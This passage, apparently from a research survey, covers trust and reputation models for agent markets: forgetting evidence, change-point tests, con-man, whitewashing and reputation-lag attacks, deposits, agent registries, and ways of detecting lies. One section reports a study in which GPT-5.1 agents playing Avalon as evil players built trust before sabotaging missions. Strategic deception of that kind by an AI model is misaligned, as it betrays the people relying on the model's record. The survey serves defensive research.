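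The weights don't protect the first victim, because every round before the large order was honest and the score was 1 with or without them. They also make the record less informative. By a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 21 weighted orders provide about as much information as 1.4 equally weighted ones. A seller can also exploit the weights. After honestly delivering one order worth 100, it could cheat on 25 orders worth 1 each without its score falling below 0.8, though those frauds would cost buyers only 25 in total.

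To protect the first victim, the buyer has to limit the size of the order. For example, it could limit each order to a quarter of the total value the seller has honestly delivered. After twenty honest deliveries worth 1 each, the limit would be 5. A seller that always received the largest order allowed would need to make 14 more honest deliveries before it could get an order worth 100.

Kerr and Cohen's own system, Basic Trunits, works in a similar way, but the market operator enforces the limit. Each seller holds a stock of trust units and must set some aside for every sale, with the number depending on the sale's value. The seller gets the units back with some extra if it delivers honestly and loses them if it cheats. The operator blocks any sale for which the seller has too few units.

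Kerr and Cohen acknowledge that a seller with steady business collects more units than it needs and can cheat with the surplus, and that a seller planning to leave the market can cheat with its whole stock. They also note that new sellers need some units to start with, which a cheat could collect repeatedly by returning under new identities.

### Forgetting old evidence

A common way to make a slow score react faster is to forget old evidence gradually. Before adding each new round, the buyer multiplies its count of honest rounds and its count of all rounds by a factor r below 1. With r = 0.9, the record never counts for more than ten new rounds. The score of a partner with a long perfect record drops to 0.90 after one lie, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three, so it falls below 0.8 at the third lie instead of the 26th.

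Forgetting also makes honest partners' scores fall faster. A score of 0.95 drops to 0.86 after one failure and 0.77 after two in a row. An honest seller that fails in 5% of rounds would drop below 0.8 about once every 180 rounds. A buyer that ordered weekly from each of 1,000 such sellers, and shunned any that dropped below 0.8, would at first lose five or six honest sellers a week. Forgetting also helps deceivers recover. After its third lie, the deceiver needs only three honest rounds to get back above 0.8, if anyone will still deal with it.

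ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone show in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that forgetting also limits how certain an agent can become. With r = 0.9, they say an agent can become only as certain as an ordinary Beta estimate is after eight observations, although their formula gives ten. If the limit is ten, the Beta estimate for a partner that never fails cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. A buyer that gains 1 from a good round and loses 100 from a bad one needs a trust value of 0.99 before it will order, so it would never order from anyone.

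ElSalamouny and colleagues then examined when forgetting improves predictions. They modeled the partner as a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between internal states that the observer cannot see. Each state has its own probability of success. They measured prediction error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities of success in the next round. They derived a formula for this error over long records and applied it to a partner with four states, whose probabilities of success were 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

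When this partner changed state in more than half of the rounds, forgetting made the estimate worse, because recent behaviour was a poor guide to the next round. Moderate forgetting worked best when the partner usually stayed in the same state. When it did so in more than 90% of rounds, small changes in r had a large effect on the error. A partner that never changes is best judged on its whole record. One rule of thumb sets r at 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of rounds over which behaviour stays roughly constant, but the buyer rarely knows m.

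A deceiver changes its behavior deliberately and can adapt to the buyer's choice of r. In *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models*, Staab and Engel treat the choice of settings as a game against such an opponent. The designer fixes the settings first, and the attacker then studies them and picks the strategy that earns it the most. The designer therefore chooses the settings that give the best result against the response it expects.

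Their example was a computing grid, in which a master sends work to other people's machines and hides test problems with known answers among the real ones. For each group of settings, a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions through selection and random variation, searched for the best attack among six patterns, such as a constant error rate or one that rose and fell in waves. The most successful pattern was to work honestly for several rounds, return wrong results once, and start again. It made up 43% of the best attacks, and the next most common pattern made up 17%.

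The best setting multiplied old evidence by 0.6 after each interaction. Evidence fades much faster at this rate than at r = 0.9, but each interaction included at least five test problems, so the master learned more from it than a buyer learns from one delivery. Tuning raised the master's average payoff only slightly, from 80.9 with one of the worse combinations reported to 83.0 with the best settings. The test problems already limited the damage an attacker could do, whatever its trust value.

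### Testing for a change in behaviour

Forgetting discards old rounds even if nothing has changed. A change-point test instead checks for evidence that the partner has started to behave differently. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a well-known one, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, in 1954. It resembles Wald's test, except that the buyer never clears the seller for good. Whenever the likelihood ratio falls below 1, the buyer resets it to 1, so a seller cannot use a long honest record to offset later lies.

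As assumed earlier, honest sellers fail 5% of the time and deceivers 50%. With an exclusion threshold of 19, two lies in a row are enough to exclude a seller, even after 100 honest rounds.

The table compares this test with the two scores. The last column shows how often a seller could lie without ever being excluded, if it spaced its lies evenly and made no honest mistakes.

| Rule for excluding a seller | Consecutive lies needed after 100 honest rounds | Average rounds before excluding an honest seller that fails 5% of the time | Lying it never catches |
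|---|---|---|---|
| e/n below 0.8 | 26 | Very long, once the record is long | 1 round in 5 |
| e/n with r = 0.9, below 0.8 | 3 | About 180 | 1 round in 7 |
| CUSUM, threshold 19 | 2 | About 160 | 1 round in 5 |
| CUSUM, threshold 1,000 | 3 | More than 1,000 | 1 round in 5 |

With a CUSUM threshold of 1,000 instead of 19, the buyer excludes far fewer honest sellers. It needs only one more lie to catch a seller that lies every time, but the average delay in catching one that fails half the time rises from about four rounds to about nine. The test has no advantage against a seller that spaces out its lies, because four kept promises are enough to cancel one failure.

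### Deceivers that space out their lies

In *DART*, Salehi-Abari and White call this pattern a con-man attack. Their attacker cooperated a fixed number of times, defected once, and repeated the cycle for 400 rounds. They tested it against three established trust models: Regret, FIRE and one by Yu and Singh. Regret's trust value for the attacker, on a scale from −1 to +1, settled at 0.66 with five cooperations before each defection, 0.90 with twenty and 0.95 with forty. FIRE gives more weight to recent rounds and reacted more strongly to each defection, but the attacker could still exploit both FIRE and Yu and Singh's model.

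Regret's values almost exactly match e/n after conversion to the same scale. An attacker that cooperates twenty times before each defection keeps its word in 95% of rounds, so the score is accurate as an average, but it does not predict which round the attacker will defect in.

Salehi-Abari and White argue that designers should test trust models for exploitation resistance, which means that an attacker who knows a model's rules and settings still cannot take advantage of it. They call a model vulnerable if an attacker can remain trusted while earning more than honest agents do. The risk is low if the attack works only for some settings and the attacker has to know them. It is medium if the attack works for any settings but the attacker has to know them, and high if the attacker can succeed without knowing them.

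Their remedy, a model called AER, lowers trust by more with each defection and rebuilds it more slowly afterwards. In their simulations, the con-man ended with a low trust value however many times it cooperated between defections, and needed a very large number of cooperative rounds to recover.

This protection could harm honest agents. The attacker that defected once in 21 rounds failed about as often as an honest seller with a 5% error rate. A model that uses only successes and failures has little basis for distinguishing them, so AER would probably rate the honest seller as untrustworthy too. AER suits markets where honest agents almost never fail.

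### Deceiving many partners before reports spread

Even a perfect change-point test needs evidence, which may arrive late. In a reputation lag attack, an agent deceives more partners before reports of its earlier lies reach them. Sirur distinguishes the time reports take to spread from the time a victim takes to notice the deception. In Kerr and Cohen's market, a buyer learns only after 14 days whether a seller has cheated. A seller with ten orders a day could therefore cheat 140 times before the first victim found out.

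Kerr and Cohen's attacker behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then left the market. With steady sales and a 25% profit margin, it would earn 75% more over the 60 days than an honest seller.

In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) simulated how reports spread among 400 users. Pairs of connected users talked at random times and shared everything they knew about the attacker. A user refused to deal with the attacker after learning of at least five more cheats than honest deals. (The paper states this limit inconsistently, but five fits its totals.) If news spread instantly, an attacker that only cheated would succeed five times in total. If it could cheat every user five times before any of them talked, it would succeed 2,000 times.

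The attacker's speed mattered most. The users together held about 4,000 conversations per unit of time. An attacker that made attempts much less often than that did little better than it would have if news had spread instantly, while one that made them much more often approached 2,000 cheats. On a logarithmic scale of speed, the attacker's success rose most steeply when it made attempts about as often as the users talked.

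Honest deals helped an attacker much more if they came before its cheats. When a fast attacker mixed the two at random, each honest deal gained it about one extra cheat. Waiting at random made its results worse, because reports of its earlier cheats spread in the meantime. But an attacker that completed 64 honest deals and waited for the news to reach everyone before it started cheating could approach 27,600 cheats, or 400 more for each honest deal. The wait was short, because news of one deal took an average of 0.835 units of time to reach all the users.

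The attacker's choice of victims mattered less. Sirur and Muller let the attacker favour users with few connections, who would presumably spread news of a deception more slowly. On a network where some users had many more connections than others, this strategy helped slow attackers a little but made fast attackers slightly less successful, because they kept returning to users who had already rejected them. It made almost no difference on a more uniform network. Attackers that could see which users still trusted them did modestly better, mainly at medium speeds.

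The largest totals require speeds that Sirur and Muller consider unrealistic when users communicate quickly, but not when news takes days or weeks to spread. The model also leaves out the price of each deal and any cost of honest behaviour.

Sirur also proved that finding the attacker's best sequence of actions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But an attacker can do well without finding the best sequence.

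Sirur and Muller suggest speeding up communication or limiting how often an agent can act. Sirur adds that forgetting could help, because the honest deals would lose weight while the attacker waited, and that a market could limit how many deals an agent has open at once. Basic Trunits has such a limit, because a seller cannot use the same units to secure two sales at the same time. A seller with enough units for ten orders could not cheat an eleventh buyer while the first ten were still waiting for their goods.

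### Testing trust models against strategic sellers

Kerr and Cohen tested these attacks on five systems, including Basic Trunits, TRAVOS, the Beta Reputation System and a model by Yu and Singh. Their market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack being tested. Buyers always reported honestly, and every buyer received all the reports in systems that used them. These conditions favoured the trust systems, but Kerr and Cohen report that the attacking sellers cheated successfully without knowing which system the buyers used.

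They also discovered an attack they call proliferation, in which a seller offers the same product through many accounts to make buyers more likely to choose one of them. Salehi-Abari and White object that proliferation and returning under a new name exploit weak identity checks, and that the results depend on the market's rules as well as on the trust models. This objection matters to a designer comparing scoring formulas, but the buyer loses the same money whichever part of the system fails.

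The high share of cheats also makes this a harsh test. Kerr and Cohen defend it by arguing that successful cheating would attract more cheats, and that a system meant to stop cheating should still work when cheating is common.

### Language-model agents that delay sabotage

The sellers in these simulations followed strategies that the researchers had written. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* examined whether language-model agents would choose to build trust before deceiving. Agents running on GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete three of five missions, and two evil players, who know each other's roles, try to make three fail. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, all the players discuss it and vote, and the members of an approved team secretly choose success or failure. The mission fails if any member chooses failure. The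 evil side can also win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows which players are evil.

In 128 of the games, agents kept notes on one another from earlier games. In a series of 50 games, the two players described favourably most often in these notes by game 20 joined 46% more approved teams in the later games than the two described favourably least often. The experiment assigned new roles at random in every game, so this trust had little basis. One agent warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player was now evil.

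Evil players let early missions succeed in five of six games at medium reasoning effort and four of six at high effort, which together give the 75%. At low effort, they did this in none of the six games in the same experiment. They did it in 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort, which gives the 36%. The results suggest that agents given more time to reason delay sabotage more often, but there were only 12 games at medium and high effort, and the rate was no higher at high effort than at medium.

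Evil players were instructed to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy" and to choose success or failure strategically, but they were not told to wait before sabotaging a mission. They may also have a simpler reason to let the first mission succeed, since it has only two members and sabotage would immediately leave just two suspects. The paper does not report whether evil teams that waited won more often.

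All the agents used models from one family, and different prompts might lead to different behaviour, according to the paper. Waiting also carries little risk in Avalon, because the evil side can let two missions succeed and still win by sabotaging the other three. A seller may have to deliver good batches for months to build a record worth exploiting, and a five-mission game cannot test whether a language-model agent would be that patient.

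## Judging an agent that has no record

A deceptive seller can cheat on its first order and leave before the buyer or any witness has scored a round with it. The buyer can still guess how the seller will act from how newcomers usually behave, look at the seller's visible features, ask for a guarantee, or keep the first order small.

### Choosing a default trust value

The simplest approach is to give every newcomer the same default trust value, such as the 0.5 at which the Beta estimate starts. The buyer then orders from every newcomer, honest or deceptive, if the default is above its threshold for ordering, and from none if it is below.

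The right default level of trust in a new agent is the share of newcomers that will be honest, which can be far lower than the share of all sellers that are honest. Suppose a market has 1,000 established honest sellers, and five more honest ones join each week. It also has ten cheats. Each lies on its first order, loses its customers and returns the next week under a new name, a practice known as whitewashing. Cheats make up only about 1% of sellers but two-thirds of newcomers. If a buyer gains 1 from a good order and loses 10 from a bad one, it loses 95 overall by ordering once from each of that week's newcomers. The five honest newcomers would each have to fill another 19 orders to make up the loss.

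The buyer can estimate the default from how earlier newcomers turned out, which here gives 0.33. But a higher default gives deceivers more reason to return as newcomers, which lowers the share of newcomers that are honest.

### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed whitewashing with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who defect get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. In each period the players meet in random pairs, then a share α of them leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

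If names are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. This stops working when players can change names for free, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

The players could instead agree that everyone will defect forever after the first defection. In theory this threat deters them all from defecting, but a single malicious player or one accidental defection would end cooperation for good.

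In Friedman and Resnick's alternative, newcomers "pay dues" by cooperating even though established players sometimes defect against them. The dues must be large enough to offset the gain from cheating. Suppose α is 0.1, so that players stay for ten periods on average, and cheating another established player gains 1 point. One cheater in ten leaves before being punished, so the others must each lose about 1.1 points by starting again as newcomers. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players must then defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers.

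With each such defection, the newcomer loses 2 points and the established player gains only 1. Over a lifetime, the average player earns about half a point less than the 10 it would earn under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be far enough ahead of newcomers that they would lose by starting again, so honest newcomers are at a disadvantage even if nobody is cheating on purpose.

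The proof assumes a complete and accurate public history. If others noticed only half of all defections, the penalty for starting again would have to double. With α at 0.1, established players would need to defect in 117% of their meetings with newcomers. This is impossible, so dues of this kind would no longer deter cheating.

An entry fee for each new name can replace the dues. It wastes nothing, because someone else receives the money, but it can keep honest players out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to deter a wealthy player from cheating for 1 point, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 and so would never join.

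Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person a single permanent name per market. The intermediary signs the name without seeing it, using a blind signature, so it can refuse second requests without learning who uses which name. Players can then trust newcomers at once and refuse to deal with anyone who lacks such a name. The intermediary must recognise a person who applies twice, which in a market of software agents would mean recognising the owner, who might run thousands of programs.

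### Learning stereotypes from known agents

A single default ignores everything the buyer can see about a newcomer. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, let agents learn stereotypes from the partners they know and apply them to the ones they don't. A buyer could do this in four steps:

1. It lists the visible features of every seller it has dealt with, next to that seller's record.
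2. It fits a statistical model that predicts honesty from the features.
3. It uses the model's prediction, a, as the newcomer's starting trust value.
4. It adds the newcomer's own rounds as they come in.

If the prediction counts for w imaginary rounds, the trust value after n real rounds, e of them honest, is:

(w × a + e) / (w + n)

For example, suppose a buyer has dealt with 40 sellers, 20 of which attach a test report to each batch. Those 20 kept their word in 90% of rounds, and the others in 60%. A newcomer that attaches reports starts at 0.9. With w at 2, it drops to 0.6 after one lie and 0.45 after two. A newcomer without reports starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.84 after three honest rounds. After ten honest rounds, the two newcomers would score 0.98 and 0.93, so by then the stereotype hardly matters.

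Burnett and colleagues report that stereotypes can make an agent more confident in its evaluation of a partner when it has little experience of that partner and few reports about it. Agents can also share their stereotypes, which gives a newcomer a kind of reputation before anyone has dealt with it. Stereotypes can also expose biased witnesses. If a witness consistently rates sellers from one region lower than the buyer's own records justify, the buyer can correct for the bias.

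A deceiver can defeat the method by copying the right features. Suppose ten cheats start attaching forged test reports, and each gets its first order at a trust value of 0.9. Once the buyer adds their records, the average for sellers with reports falls to 0.6, the same as for sellers without, and honest sellers no longer benefit from their reports. A feature stays useful only if it is harder for a deceiver to acquire than for an honest seller. A ten-year-old account, for example, is much harder to produce than a description, which anyone can copy in a minute.

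A stereotype can also shut out honest members of a distrusted group. Suppose twelve of the sellers without reports always keep their word and the other eight never do. If the buyer orders only from sellers with trust scores above 0.8, it will reject every newcomer without reports, although 60% of them are honest, and it will gather no new evidence about the group. If the buyer shares its stereotype, others that have never dealt with the group may avoid those sellers too.

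Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. Şensoy (2014) modelled stereotypical bias in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that one player's bias can give the others a reason to defect. Bias in just one of two players can determine whether they come to trust each other. In the market, a buyer might assume that certain sellers always exaggerate, and pay them for a 60 whenever they announce an 80. A seller then earns nothing extra by delivering an 80, so it may as well deliver a 60.

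### Certificates and insurance

A newcomer without a record can borrow credibility from a company the buyer already knows. Hauke, Volk and colleagues, in *Integrating Indicators of Trustworthiness into Reputation-based Trust Models*, worked out formulas for several ways of doing this. With a certificate, the newcomer's starting trust value becomes:

max(f, min(p, q))

Here f is the buyer's usual default, p is its trust in the certifier, and q is the quality level on the certificate. If f is 0.5, p is 0.9 and q is 0.85, the newcomer starts at 0.85. If p is only 0.6, the newcomer starts at 0.6.

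After each order, the certifier's score rises or falls with the seller's. This gives certifiers a reason to check carefully, but it also penalises them for rating mediocre sellers accurately. If a certifier correctly rates its sellers at 0.6, 40% of their orders will fail, so its own score will settle near 0.6. If it then certifies an excellent seller at 0.95, the buyer will count that certificate as 0.6.

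A false certificate helps a deceiver for several rounds. In Hauke and colleagues' model, with a maximum of ten expected rounds of evidence, a deceiver that starts at 0.95 because of its certificate still scores 0.61 after its first lie, more than an uncertified stranger's 0.5. After its second lie, it scores 0.42. Without the certificate, it would start at 0.5 and score 0.32 after the first lie and 0.22 after the second. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that the higher starting value gives malicious sellers more to exploit.

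A simulation tested certificates in a market with 250 buyers and 15 sellers over 800 rounds, adding a sixteenth seller with an honesty of 0.95 at round 300. Certificates made no difference in the early rounds but helped buyers find the new seller. The certifiers were honest and always certified sellers at 0.1 below their true quality. The result therefore shows how much truthful certificates help buyers, but it doesn't measure how often real certifiers approve deceivers.

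Insurance reduces the buyer's loss if the order goes wrong, without changing the newcomer's trust value. In the earlier example, with a trust value of 0.5, a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, the buyer loses 4.5 on average on the first order. If an insurer pays 95% of valid claims and making a claim costs nothing, the buyer instead gains 0.25 on average, before the premium.

The insurer, however, pays out an average of 4.75 per order. If it charges that much, the buyer is back to losing 4.5. Insurance makes the order worthwhile only if the insurer knows more about the seller than the buyer does, can recover the money from cheats, or accepts a loss. The buyer can therefore learn something about the seller from the price of the insurance. An insurer that charges 0.1 for this cover and wants to stay in business must expect to pay out on only about 1% of orders.

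In Hauke and colleagues' simulation, insurance raised buyers' average gains significantly during the first 250 rounds, when they were still trying out bad sellers. After that, their gains approached those of uninsured buyers. A third method, in which sellers vouch for one another, did better after the early rounds, because trustworthy sellers left coalitions with unreliable ones.

### A deposit that makes the first lie unprofitable

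A deposit makes the newcomer itself pay for a lie. Suppose an order is worth 100. An honest seller earns a profit of 25, while a cheat ships nothing and keeps all 100, which is 75 more. The seller leaves a deposit D with an arbiter, who keeps it if the seller appears to have cheated and otherwise returns it.

The arbiter makes mistakes. Suppose it keeps the deposit after 80% of frauds, and also after 5% of honest orders, because some goods arrive damaged. An honest seller then expects to earn 25 − 0.05D, and a cheat 100 − 0.8D. Honesty pays better when:

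0.75 × D > 75

The deposit must therefore be more than 100. At 110, an honest seller expects to earn 19.50 and a dishonest one expects to earn 12. The calculation ignores later orders the seller would lose by cheating, so it holds even for a seller that plans to leave after one sale.

The next table shows how the required deposit depends on the arbiter. The last column gives an honest seller's average profit at that deposit.

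| Share of frauds that cost the seller its deposit | Deposit must exceed | Honest seller's profit per order |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83 | 20.80 |
| 80% | 100 | 20.00 |
| 50% | 167 | 16.70 |
| 20% | 500 | 0 |

If the arbiter catches only one fraud in five, a deposit large enough to deter cheats takes the honest seller's entire profit. A buyer protected by a deposit therefore doesn't need the seller's record, but does need someone who can judge a delivery. Friedman and Resnick consider entry fees simpler because nobody has to decide who misbehaved. But a fee of 100 would cost an honest newcomer the profit from its first four orders, while a deposit is returned.

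Each open order also needs its own deposit. If one deposit of 110 covers ten orders at once, a cheat can collect 1,000 but lose only 110. The arbiter should not hand the whole deposit to the buyer, because a buyer that receives more than its loss has a reason to invent complaints.

### Starting with small orders

The buyer doesn't need an arbiter if it keeps the first order small. Suppose it gives a newcomer a first order worth 1 and doubles the value after every honest delivery, up to 64, before moving to the usual 100. A cheat that always lies on its first order then gets 1 for each name it uses instead of 100. Unlike a deposit, this also limits the damage from a seller that does not care about money.

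Starting new sellers with small orders protects buyers only if opening an account costs more than the first order is worth. Otherwise, a cheat can open a hundred accounts and collect a payment of 1 through each. A patient cheat can also deliver honestly until the orders are large enough to be worth stealing.

This protection also costs honest newcomers money. Their first seven orders add up to 127 instead of 700, which at a 25% margin means about 143 in lost profit. Friedman and Resnick show that slow starts are less efficient than dues because nobody receives the lost profit, whereas dues at least benefit the established players. They give the example of new eBay sellers, who may have to accept lower prices. A discount gives the buyer part of what the newcomer loses, but it puts more of the buyer's money at risk than a small first order does.

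### What agent registries provide

Registries for AI agents now face this problem in practice. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. The validation registry records independent checks, for example by validators that rerun a job and stake money on the answer. The proposal leaves it to other systems to score agents and penalize bad validators.

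In the 2025 draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. The version that went live in January 2026 has no such rule. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that any account except those of an agent's owner and operators can rate it, without proof of a purchase. They collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

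| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
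| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On each blockchain, a single top rating is enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, the median agent had received payments of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of that rating. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced to the same source of funds. A shared source suggests that the same party controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, since strangers might have received their first funds from one exchange.

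The registries don't provide much information for forming stereotypes either. About 98,700 agents had a usable description, but 77% of them used one of the 50 most common texts. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer. Because feedback is attached to the identity, a deceiver could buy an honest agent's record instead of building one.

ERC-8004 thus provides names and a public place for feedback, which a trust model needs, but the proposal includes no test of whether buyers can use them to detect deception. Xiong and colleagues measured how easily someone can manipulate the ratings, but did not establish whether manipulated ratings had led to losses. They found no validation registry, which would check an agent's work, operating on the three blockchains, so there were no validation results to assess.

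Ethereum's *ERC-8107* lets agents sign endorsements of one another. If an agent has refused to rely on another, that refusal overrides other agents' endorsements in its own decisions. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different blockchains and keep its penalties on record even if it removes a link. That stops an agent from escaping a penalty by relinking the same account, but the rule by itself does not stop an owner from starting again with a new account.

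*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered agents at more than 550,000 by October 2026. It proposes limiting losses instead of relying on scores. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts another. A payment goes through only if chains of these limits between the payer and the seller can carry it, and it uses up that capacity until the payer reports a satisfactory result. If honest agents extend a total of 20 to a group of cheats, they can have no more than 20 at risk with the group at any time, however many names it creates. In tests on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities.

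AgentValve does not identify the cheats, and it relies on a set of starting agents its designers assume are honest. A new seller gets its first link by paying one of these agents a fee, so honest newcomers again bear a cost to enter.

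## Checking a statement instead of waiting for a record

Deposits, small first orders and trust limits reduce the possible loss from a lie, but they do not identify which announcement is false. To find out, the buyer can compare an announcement with what it would expect this seller to say, or measure the goods before paying. Either method can catch a seller's first lie.

### Predicting what a seller should announce

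The correlation method that Johnson and Santos proposed in *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I* relies on prediction. If two agents' opinions have usually risen and fallen together, one agent's opinion helps to predict the other's. A buyer could use the method in four steps:

1. It calculates from past statements how closely each agent's statements have moved with the suspect's.
2. It predicts the suspect's next statement from what the closest agents are saying now.
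3. It measures the gap between the prediction and the actual statement.
4. If the gap is unusually large, it looks for the cause, which may be deception or error.

Johnson and Santos keep the last step separate from the others, so that an agent can notice something odd before it has an explanation.

Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, predict the suspect's statement with GroupLens, a 1994 method for recommending news articles. The method starts from the suspect's usual statement and adjusts it by the average amount that the other agents have departed from their own usual statements, giving more weight to agents whose statements correlate more strongly with the suspect's.

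For example, suppose four sellers buy ore from the same mine, so the quality of their goods tends to change together. The buyer wants to check seller D, which usually announces a quality of 70. The other three have announced the following:

| Seller | Correlation with D | Usual announcement | Today's announcement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 75 | 55 | −20 |
| B | 0.8 | 70 | 55 | −15 |
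| C | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The weighted average change is:

(0.9 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−15) + 0.5 × (−10)) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = −15.9

The buyer therefore expects D to announce about 54, but D announces 85. If the standard deviation of past prediction errors is 8, the buyer knows before ordering anything that D's announcement is almost four standard deviations above the expected value.

D may be lying, but it may also have misread its gauge or found better ore elsewhere, so a large gap is a reason to inspect the batch rather than shun D.

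A common threshold is three standard deviations. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, an honest statement misses by that much about once in 370 times. For other distributions the rate can be as high as one in nine, so the buyer should check the threshold against the errors it has recorded.

Santos and Li report that the method was effective in their 2010 experiments and that several factors changed the detection rate. They also ran preliminary experiments on honest errors and on groups with more than one deceiver. Several deceivers can defeat the method by shifting their announcements together. If A and B were D's accomplices, and A announced 20 more than usual and B 15 more, the buyer would expect D to announce 81, so D's 85 would look normal.

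### Separating a lie from a mistake

Li and Santos test a speaker's claims in two ways. They call a claim inconsistent if it contradicts what the speaker would normally believe, and untruthful if it contradicts what honest agents who reached the same conclusion believe. A speaker that has changed its mind fails only the first test, and one with an original idea fails only the second. A liar fails both, but a speaker that has made random mistakes may also fail both.

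Li and Santos therefore look at the pattern of the suspicious claims. They argue that a deceiver, unlike an agent making random mistakes, starts with the conclusion it wants others to accept and adjusts its other claims to support it.

They tested this on a simulated court case from a television drama, in which a woman makes a false accusation. They used a Bayesian network, which links claims by their probabilities, to generate her honest story and her false one. They also created 29 honest agents by slightly altering such networks, 19 from the accuser's beliefs and 10 from those of a genuine victim. All 30 agents supplied 100 earlier sets of opinions, which contained no lies.

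The accuser's false story changed nine claims. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the inconsistency test flagged eight of them and narrowly missed the ninth, which scored 2.93. Three other claims could have changed but did not, and all scored below 0.5, so there were no false alarms.

The test for untruthfulness did much worse. Three claims in the false story differed from a real victim's, but they scored only 0.95 to 1.59, so a threshold of three would have missed them all. Li and Santos attribute this to the similarity between the accuser's beliefs and the victim's. This matters for newcomers because a buyer that does not know a speaker can apply only this second test.

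Looking for a purpose behind the inconsistencies separated the lie from random error more clearly. Six of the seven inconsistent claims in the false story matched what the conclusion and the known evidence required, compared with none of the three in a typical story with random errors.

The experiment uses one story with one deceiver, and the simulation produced her lies by the same backward reasoning that the method looks for. It therefore shows that the method can recognise such lies, but not that real deceivers lie this way. The accuser could also compare her with 19 near-copies, which few sellers could do.

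### The history that comparison still needs

This approach can flag a suspect's first lie because it needs no record of past lies, but it does require many of the suspect's past statements. With only ten shared topics, two unrelated agents have a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.63 in either direction. A buyer that compares a new seller with 29 unrelated agents has about a 77% chance of finding at least one correlation that strong, and any predictions based on it would be worthless.

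The past statements also have to be honest. If D has always exaggerated by 20 points, the prediction will include that exaggeration, and D's next exaggerated statement will match it. Comparison between agents therefore detects a change in behaviour but misses a lasting habit. A record of outcomes detects both, since a buyer that measured D's deliveries would soon notice the exaggeration.

### Measuring the goods before paying

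The most direct method is to check whether the announcement is true. If the buyer can measure a batch before paying for it, the buyer loses no more than the cost of the check, even when the seller is a stranger telling a first lie.

Let q be the probability that the announcement is false, L the loss from a false one and c the cost of a check. If a check finds every bad batch, the buyer should prefer checking to trusting when:

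q × L > c

The partner that fails in 5% of rounds brings the buyer a gain of 1 in a good round and a loss of 100 in a bad one. Without checks, the buyer loses an average of 4.05 a round. With a check that costs 0.5 each round, the buyer gains an average of 0.45, because it pays only for the good batches.

Checking a statement is often difficult or impossible. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that a buyer may need considerable time to tell genuine goods from fakes, and that checking an AI agent may involve simulating its program. Reviews can save the buyer some of this work, but they may be false too.

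### Checking less often after a good start

Perret and colleagues define trust as a decision to monitor a partner less. This lets an observer measure trust from an agent's behaviour without knowing what the agent believes.

They modelled the decision in repeated two-player games, where mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round and each check deducts 0.25 points. A trusting cooperator starts with tit-for-tat and checks every move. After three cooperative rounds, it cooperates without checking 75% of the time and checks the other 25%. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat and checks every round from then on.

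In a 50-round game, two players that always check earn 37.5 points each. Two trusting cooperators check about 15 times each and earn about 46.3 points each.

The model also includes an exploiter, which cooperates until its partner relaxes and then always defects. Suppose defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points, the highest temptation in the model. By Perret and colleagues' formula, an exploiter earns about 10 points over 50 rounds against a trusting cooperator, because the partner soon discovers the defection. It would have earned far more by cooperating. In games of up to about ten rounds, however, exploiting earns more than cooperating. If the partner checks only 4% of the time, the exploiter earns about 45 points in 50 rounds, almost as much as the 49 that a trusting cooperator would.

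Perret and colleagues (2026) let successful strategies spread through a population of 100 agents. Reduced checking raised cooperation most where checks took a lot from an agent's payoff and the temptation to defect was high. It had little effect in coordination games, where a player does best to cooperate if its partner does, because agents that always cooperated could succeed there without checking.

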